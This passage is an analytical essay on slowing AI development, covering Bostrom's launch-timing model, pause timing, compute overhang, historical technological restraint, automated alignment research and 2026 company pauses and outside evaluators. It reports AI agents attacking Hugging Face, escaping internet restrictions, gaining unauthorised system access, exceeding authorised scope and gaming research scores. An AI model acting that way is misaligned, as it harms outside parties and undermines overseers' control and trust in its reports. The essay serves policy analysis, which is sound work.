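Bostrom allows for concern about others. An old man may want a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, but she may want an earlier one for his, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be right for living relatives, but the argument doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue.

Another problem is that Bostrom's first test uses average years of life. He says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would then pass the test, since the average is 42 years, but few would call that a benefit to existing people.

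Interests conflict even among people who care only about their own lives. Under the formula, at the same rate of a tenth a year, someone with ten years left should want a launch at a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk is 13%. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor also have more to gain and less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes the gamble. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would be too much.

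The long lives are also an assumption. If success raised life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400, the launch threshold would drop from 19% to 6%. And if medicine could extend life without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during the wait. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the death rate from ageing will fall by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait for safer AI as would die now during a wait of under ten years.

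He answers that such a breakthrough would lengthen the best pause, but usually not by much, because most of the safety gains come early and he discounts the future by 3% a year. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause is long in the riskiest scenarios. But he treats the breakthrough as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. Rodriguez points out that today's models would stay in use if work on stronger ones stopped, and could still transform medicine. Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would cut deaths quickly, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take years. Still, the sooner existing AI brings new treatments, the less people would lose by waiting.

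### Richer lives instead of longer ones

Economists often approach this question in terms of income, and their answer then depends heavily on risk aversion. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, described in Bostrom's review of earlier work, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant chance of human extinction each year. The best running time is highly sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

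An example with invented figures shows why. Two people value a year of life at five times their annual income. For the first, every doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, so a year at c times today's income is worth 5 + ln c. For the second, satisfaction approaches a ceiling, and the year is worth 6 − 1/c. Dying is worth 0 to both. If AI would make them ten times richer, the first should accept up to a 32% risk of extinction and the second up to 15%. If it would make them a thousand times richer, the first should accept up to 58%, but the second only 17%, which is about the most they would accept at any income.

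Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption, because someone who has everything she could buy can still enjoy another year. According to Bostrom, Jones finds that people can tolerate far more total risk if AI also reduces deaths. This is why the two models seem to point in different directions. The economic growth in Jones's model may not justify much danger by itself, whereas the 1,400 years of life in Bostrom's can justify almost any.

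Bostrom includes some risk aversion by treating the value of x years of life as proportional to x^0.74. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling her remaining years and dying at once, but would barely accept the gamble if the chance of doubling were 60%. For her, the break-even risk in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to 93%. Anyone who would refuse the gamble even at 60% is more cautious than the model assumes.

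Jones argued in 2016 that richer societies may have reason to restrain growth in favour of safety, because their people come to value another year of life more than another purchase. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same idea in a 2020 model to argue for faster growth. If societies can already build terrible weapons but are too poor to spend heavily on protection, growing faster gets them through the dangerous period sooner. That argument is less persuasive when the source of the growth is also the main danger.

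### Before training, before internal use or before release

Bostrom models the launch as a single event, though he accepts that in reality it may be spread over many steps. A company can delay at several of them:

| When the delay comes | What people can do in the meantime | What it doesn't deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the computers that will hold the model; fix the training data and tasks | Faults that only a finished model would show |
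| Before internal use | Test the finished model in confinement | Theft of the model; faults that it hides in tests |
| Before release | Watch how it behaves at work in the company; warn outsiders who must defend against misuse | Harm from the company's own use |

A delay before internal use looks best for preventing loss of control. Researchers can already study the model at that stage, but it isn't yet writing code for its successor or running with access to the company's systems. A delay before release comes too late for that danger, although it helps against misuse by customers.

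A delay before training teaches us the least, but some problems are much easier to fix then. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run partly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The company is also revising its pre-training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and the effects of bad data or tasks are hard to undo later.

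A pause that banned all internal use would lose much of the safety windfall Bostrom describes, because that windfall depends partly on the new system helping with safety research. During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, a new model may still work on security and safety if the company has judged it safe to use internally. This exception seems sensible, but it would also let a model that was hiding its aims work on the safeguards meant to catch it.

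Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives a reason to spread delay over the whole process in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He distinguishes safety progress, the ability to develop new capabilities safely, from the abilities to judge how risky they are and to hold them back. At each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the AIs they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith thinks having AI do alignment research would help a lot, because developers could then do more safety work in the same time. On this view, a long pause at the end can't make up for a reckless step in the middle. Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI would be dangerous if one of the systems built along the way could already escape control.

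### Small releases

Developers can also make change gradual by releasing models often, in small steps. Each release lets users and regulators see what AI can do now, and the developer can watch for harm and withdraw a model that causes it. If a developer instead releases one large improvement after three years of secrecy, users and regulators can't see the progress in between, and the developer has no intermediate releases in which to spot harm.

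Starting small can make a risky technology worth adopting when adopting it everywhere at once would not be. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 hospitals could each save $1 million a year with a new AI system. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cost each hospital using it $10 million before anyone found the cause. If every hospital adopts it at once, they save $1 billion but lose $2 billion on average to the flaw. If 50 hospitals try it for a year first, their expected net loss is $50 million. There is an 80% chance that they find nothing wrong, and the other 950 can then save $950 million a year.

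This works only if the trial reveals the flaw and the damage stays in the first 50 hospitals. Small releases are therefore a good way to catch unreliable products and common kinds of misuse. They help much less against a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, and a developer can't withdraw weights it has already published for anyone to download.

Frequent releases don't slow development either. They bring in revenue for the next model and show rivals what is possible. And if a company keeps its best models internal for months, as Anthropic did with three of them in 2026, the public is adapting to weaker models than the company already has. The steps between models need to be small inside the company as well as in public releases.

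### Stored-up compute

A long pause could produce the jump in capabilities that small releases avoid. While developers stop training larger models, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. This creates an overhang, which developers can use all at once when the pause ends. Bostrom fears that the resulting burst of progress would be more dangerous than steady growth, and that the world would have had no practice with the models in between.

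The size of the overhang depends on how long the pause lasts and what it covers. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, which is equivalent to tripling capacity. If both trends continued through a two-year halt in large training runs, effective computing capacity would grow about 98-fold (3.3² × 3²). Over a six-week halt, it would grow by only about 30%.

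So the argument is much stronger against a long halt to training than against a delay of weeks. Even for a long halt, 98 is probably too high, because researchers find many better methods by training large models, and companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. If the halt also covered chip production and research into new methods, fewer chips and methods would accumulate, but it would be much harder to enforce.

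An overhang also doesn't erase all the benefits of a pause. Suppose developers stop for two years and then need one more year to get back to where they would have been. The most advanced model of that third year arrives on its original date, but safety researchers have had two years to prepare for it while development was stopped. The drawback is that society goes through three years of change in one. Lifting the limit in steps would reduce this problem, because developers could use the extra compute only gradually.

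### What the time is for

Amodei says the question about slowing down in 2023 was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception. Studying their alignment to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong and how to build AI well.

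This fits Bostrom's point that safety work goes faster once there is a relevant system to examine. The incidents of 2026 also gave developers specific faults to repair, which nobody had in 2023. But a developer can use the same reasoning every year to put off slowing down, because researchers will always learn more from the next model than from the current one. The argument therefore also needs the claim that today's models are informative enough, and the next ones dangerous enough, to justify slowing down now. Amodei makes that claim. In September 2026 he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

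He adds that a slower pace now would give the public more time to deliberate about AI, but his argument about 2023 considers only alignment research. Better computer security, new laws and trained inspectors take years, and they don't depend on having a capable model to study. A delay of two or three years in 2023 might have been quite useful for these, if anyone had used the time. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, lists security measures and stronger oversight among the uses for extra time. Anthropic said in June that it wanted the option of a slowdown so that "societal structures" and alignment research could keep up. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, Reece (2026) finds it hard to take this seriously from people who worried about GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. He also notes that a pause would suit a company whose revenue kept coming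 in while its competitors stood still. His suspicion is a good reason to ask what a company does with a delay, but it doesn't show that a delay would be useless.

How much time is enough depends mostly on how fast safety work reduces the risk. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce it. Lifland does not believe that anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. Bostrom's formula can support either view, depending on the starting risk and how fast it falls. The best wait is 1.8 years if the risk starts at 20% and falls by three-quarters each year, and 14 years if it starts at 80% and falls by a tenth each year. Neither Amodei nor Lifland gives such numbers, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how fast the risk would fall.

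They also disagree about when to begin. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, his objection is mainly about rivals, and an agreement he could trust should change his mind. If he would not, he thinks the benefits are worth the remaining risk even without a race, and he would need to show how small that risk is.

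## Whether societies can slow or redirect a technology

Amodei doubts that a pause is feasible because he thinks rivals would carry on. Many people think more broadly that technology develops regardless of what people decide, and that if one person declines to build something, someone else will. If they are right, it hardly matters how much delay would be desirable.

### The case that nobody can steer

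Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls one version of this idea the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease. A capability is something people can do, such as keeping food cold. There may be several ways to obtain it, so blocking one might not prevent people from doing so. Researchers may find an indirect way, or general progress may make the neglected way so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

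Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have to bring about the second outcome.

Bostrom's conjecture contains no dates, so it would be true whether people built superintelligence in 2030 or 2130. He also leaves open the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs in place when they do, and whether people use a capability once they have it. "Someone will build it eventually" is therefore a good argument against trying to prevent AI forever, but a poor one against trying to delay it by ten years.

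In 2015, Allan Dafoe, who now leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published a theory of what drives technology forward, which he explained in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Scholars who study single inventions closely see people arguing and choosing, while those who study centuries see trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. A community can live as it likes for a while, but it needs resources and has neighbours. Once one group adopts a technology that brings a military or economic advantage, the others must eventually copy it or lose ground.

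Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The government brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan stayed out of the arms competition for some 200 years. (He says the technology was forgotten, which goes too far, since farmers kept matchlocks for hunting.) In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and modern cannon. Within 15 years a revolution had begun to turn Japan into an industrial power.

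Competition eventually forced Japan to adopt the technology, but only after two centuries. Japan could delay that long because the sea made invasion difficult. An AI company whose rivals are a few months behind has much less protection.

Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders, who fear attack or coercion, more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology. This supports part of Dafoe's mechanism. But states mostly adopt technology that others have invented, so the argument bears more on how quickly governments would use powerful AI than on whether anyone has to invent it.

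Dafoe also thinks many breakthroughs naturally tend to come within a particular period. The main ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once any doctoral student could afford the experiments, somebody was bound to notice how well they worked. If he is right, persuading individual researchers to abstain won't delay AI for long, but making compute scarcer might.

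### Four technologies that people held back

The record of deliberate restraint is mixed, and the cases differ in ways that matter for AI:

| | What people restrained | Who restrained it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments that combined genes from different organisms | The biologists themselves, then their funders | Seven months, followed by several years of strict rules |
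| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Production and use | Governments, by treaty | Since 1989, with no end date |
| Human reproductive cloning | The birth of cloned children | Governments, funders and the medical profession | Since 1997 |
| Civil nuclear power | New reactors and, in some countries, existing ones | Regulators, voters and electricity companies, country by country | Decades, with reversals |

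In July 1974 a group of leading biologists headed by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced this moratorium with containment rules that were stricter for riskier work. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

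The rules seriously hampered some researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to go to a British military laboratory for strong enough containment, and the experiment failed. A rival team working with Genentech built the gene chemically, which the rules did not cover, and succeeded that year. The insulin went on sale in 1982, so the field as a whole lost little time.

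The moratorium probably held because it was short and narrow, and because the people who asked for it would otherwise have done the experiments themselves. They relied on a few public funders and had nothing to sell yet; Genentech did not exist until 1976. The nearest equivalent for AI would have been an agreement among academics before there were any AI companies.

Governments restricted ozone-depleting chemicals even though an established industry already made them. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to phase out production, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every country has joined the protocol,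 and CFC production has fallen almost to zero.

Manufacturers had to redesign refrigerators, foams and air conditioners, and rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund to help poorer ones switch. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

Several things made the Montreal Protocol easier to keep than most treaties. Fairly few companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, opposed limits for years, but came to support international ones when it faced regulation at home and could hope to sell the substitutes. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Cheating can also be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

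The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, but substitutes kept refrigeration available, so it doesn't count against Bostrom's conjecture. AI would be easier to restrain if it had a similar substitute. Some people hope that narrower systems, built for medicine or engineering, could provide most of the benefits of a general system without its dangers. Whether customers would accept them depends on how much worse they are than a general system.

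Restraint on human cloning has lasted without any binding worldwide treaty. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce children. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has never passed a federal ban. Nobody has produced a verified human clone, though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

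Restraint on human cloning has done little harm, apart from some laws that also obstructed stem-cell research, and it has required little sacrifice. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed embryos, and a doctor who tried this with people would risk dead or damaged children and the end of their career. Few parents want a clone, and a country gains no advantage over its neighbours by having clones. This case supports Bostrom's remark that people may obtain a capability and leave it unused, but it provides almost no evidence about whether societies can resist a strong temptation.

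Nuclear power offered much larger benefits. Yet American electricity companies ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. Fear after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima contributed to this, but so did high construction and borrowing costs and slower growth in demand. It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to restraint and how much to poor economics.

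Slowing nuclear power probably did the most harm of the four cases. Where countries burned coal instead, air pollution killed people who would otherwise have lived, because coal causes far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl. A society can therefore slow a valuable technology and be wrong to do so. It also can't always make others follow. France continued to get most of its electricity from reactors, and China built many new ones. Germany could give up nuclear power without intolerable harm because it had other sources of electricity. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no comparable substitute if the technology proved as powerful as its builders expect.

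### How common restraint is

Katja Grace thinks people greatly underestimate how often societies decline to pursue a technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists many that she believes have been slowed by concern about safety or ethics, including genetically modified food, fracking, geoengineering, recreational drugs and research on human beings. In one of her examples, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

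She also argues that economic forces are weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn this into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was holding penicillin back, however, so the example illustrates neglect more than restraint. Dafoe could also use it to support his own argument, because once the Second World War gave governments a strong reason to want penicillin, Britain and the United States went from treating a first patient in 1941 to mass production in 1944.

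Grace thinks restraint doesn't always require a treaty. People all over the world avoid eating sand because nobody wants to eat it, and they avoid Victorian dress because it would look odd. She notes that countries with quite different cultures have become similarly cautious about cloning and genetically altering people, without an explicit agreement. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human babies.

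The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected that regulation to slow AI would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that the attempt would turn AI researchers against people who work on safety. The strep A case is a fair answer to his first point, since governments do hold up research that could save lives. Grace replied to the second that many AI researchers already thought the danger was serious. The fact that 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked for a different pace in 2026 suggests that she was right, at least about a sizeable minority.

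The potential value of advanced AI is a more serious difficulty. Anthropic alone spent about twice as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as rich countries have paid into the ozone fund since 1990. Of the technologies on Grace's list, nuclear weapons come closest in strategic value, and several states built them. Grace answers that a machine likely to destroy its maker is worth nothing to its maker, so no one has an underlying economic incentive to build it. That argument holds if the makers know the danger, but an executive who puts the risk at 10% and expects a rival to go ahead anyway may still think the machine is well worth building.

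Older history offers more examples of societies that took unexpected technological paths. *No True Scotland* collects premodern cases and argues that they should carry some weight, but also considers whether they are relevant to modern technology. Historians may also undercount restraint, because a technology that nobody developed leaves few records. A long list of cases shows that restraint is possible, but counting them doesn't give a useful probability for AI. Most of the cases differ from AI in the factors that matter most: the reward for going first, the ease of finding a substitute, and the harm a rival could do to those who abstained.

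### Changing the order

Even if people will develop most technologies eventually, they can try to develop the protective ones first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the idea that societies should slow dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce such threats.

Suppose a tool for designing deadly viruses would arrive in 2030, and a way to make vaccines within days would arrive in 2034 (the dates are invented). The world would be exposed for four years. If governments bring the vaccine method forward by two years and delay the design tool by two, both arrive in 2032 and the gap disappears. People still end up with both technologies, as the conjecture predicts.

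Protective technologies can work in several ways. A seatbelt makes a dangerous technology safer, and Dafoe points out that somebody could have invented it before the car. A vaccine defends people against a harm from elsewhere. Cheap solar power replaces a more harmful technology. Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors including Dafoe developed this scheme in 2022. They stressed that the timing of each technology relative to the others matters more than its speed alone.

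Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive acceleration in 2023. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software, clean indoor air and better tools for checking information, and he prefers those that do not hand control to a central authority. This appeals to people who dislike bans, because most of the work is building things. But it protects best against misuse, since clean air and secure software would hinder a criminal much more reliably than they would hinder a hostile superintelligence.

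Dafoe considers differential development very important and very hard. He told 80,000 Hours that one first has to find two paths that would both work with some extra effort. That is already difficult, and anyone who can do it could make a great deal of money. Then one has to predict where each path leads, including the later technologies it makes possible. The intervention must also do something that others wouldn't have done anyway.

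AI poses a further problem because safety research can speed up capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came largely from researchers who cared about safety. It made models better behaved, but also helped turn them into products such as ChatGPT, which attracted the money that now funds the race to build more advanced AI.

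Research helps safety overall only if it advances safety work by more than it speeds up dangerous capabilities. A project that saves safety researchers six months of work but brings dangerous models eight months closer leaves them two months worse off. A project that saves them three months and brings those models one week closer is much better, even though it contributes less to safety work. Work on detecting models' hidden aims or protecting their weights probably has a better ratio of safety progress to capability progress than work on getting models to follow instructions, which customers pay for. Nobody has a good way to measure these ratios in advance.

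### Speeding up alignment research

AI systems may be able to do some of the protective work themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then gave agents ten faults in AI models to fix, including deception, caving in to users' mistaken beliefs, seeking power, inventing facts, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

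For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests, and the agent used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents could not copy good answers from a stronger model.

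The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their leading methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and methods chosen partly for their results on that test still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

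For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could test and revise theirs. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

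The result still matters because agents cost much less than people. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. One person's eight hours therefore cost $1,200, while running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips that train the models. For that price, a company gets many attempts, and people can refine the best ones. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference across 30 runs.

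In an early trial on a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment test covering the same ten faults. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the unfinished version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

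Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might not be caught.

The study's most important limit is that every fault already had a test. The agents could improve because they had a score to measure their progress. They would have no useful score if a fault were new, or if a model hid it whenever it recognised a test. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. They warn that harder faults may appear only during work that lasts days, and might take many long runs to observe reliably. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

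There is now decent evidence that AI can speed up the repair of known, measurable faults, many of which companies would want to fix for their customers anyway. The study did not test whether the same agents would speed up capability research even more. They might, because an agent that can raise a safety score by trial and error can try to raise any other score in the same way. Which kind of research gets ahead will depend partly on how companies divide their compute between the two.

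## What AI companies have done to slow themselves

A developer can adopt precautions without waiting for a law, and its rivals may copy them. Amodei calls this the "race to the top" and has built Anthropic's strategy around it. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also delayed training runs and releases.

### How a safer practice spreads

Amodei expects safety to spread in several ways. Anthropic publishes technical methods that other developers can use, and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. It also adopts responsible practices that lead some recruits to choose it over a competitor. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He adds that a race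 to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but sees how it could mislead the rival. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, which leads the rival to overestimate how much recruits care. He thinks the results are usually good anyway.

Recruits and customers can only reward what they can see. They can tell whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether it cut a month of testing to a week. A rival can also copy a published method easily, but it could lose the lead by copying a month's delay. The race to the top should therefore work best for easy, visible measures, and worst for the slow precautions that competition is most likely to erode.

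Amodei also admits that a leading company speeds up the field by being ahead, even though it can do more to raise other companies' standards. He says in a footnote that the strategy still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues from this that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less reason to push for first, where its rivals have to match its speed as well as its safeguards. He also considers Anthropic's own safety standard woefully inadequate, so he wouldn't be reassured if everyone reached it. Nobody has measured how much sooner dangerous models will arrive because Anthropic competes, or how much safer they will be when they do, and the argument can't be settled without knowing both.

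### Promises to stop

The companies' older commitments to slow down are conditional. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a developer commits to delay deployment or development if a model has a certain dangerous capability and the required safeguards are not yet in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they intended to establish similar ones.

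Companies can rewrite their voluntary promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company replaced the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That is a big exception because leads in AI are so short, and it weakens the promise most in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

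Anthropic also decides for itself what its policy requires and whether the policy's conditions have been met. The policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's Ajeya Cotra then wrote, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat.

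That spring Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic could still use it for its own research throughout. An unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software blog, puts the delay at about four months, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos Preview back.

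### OpenAI's pauses after Hugging Face

OpenAI interrupted training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei says the attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors convinced him that the field had to slow down. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

Anthropic had its own reasons to take that advice. It disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Freedom Bunker. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

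Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

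On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for deployment, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began to release GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

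OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent got past its internet restrictions during a training run, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India gives this account in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

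OpenAI still unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, two days after the training incident. But it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By November, Epoch AI was trying out GPT-6.2 Astra on its own staff's work.

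OpenAI said the September pause hurt it competitively. It provided the dates of both pauses and judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough to restart. The pauses count against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. But, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, a company has ordinary commercial reasons to stop and repair a product that attacks strangers' computers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

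An outsider with enough access could check when a company stops work and whether it keeps its promises. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on the same day.

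The terms of the outside evaluations took longer to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

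By 15 October, Anthropic had agreed to much better terms with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

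OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower investigation than METR had proposed |
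| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

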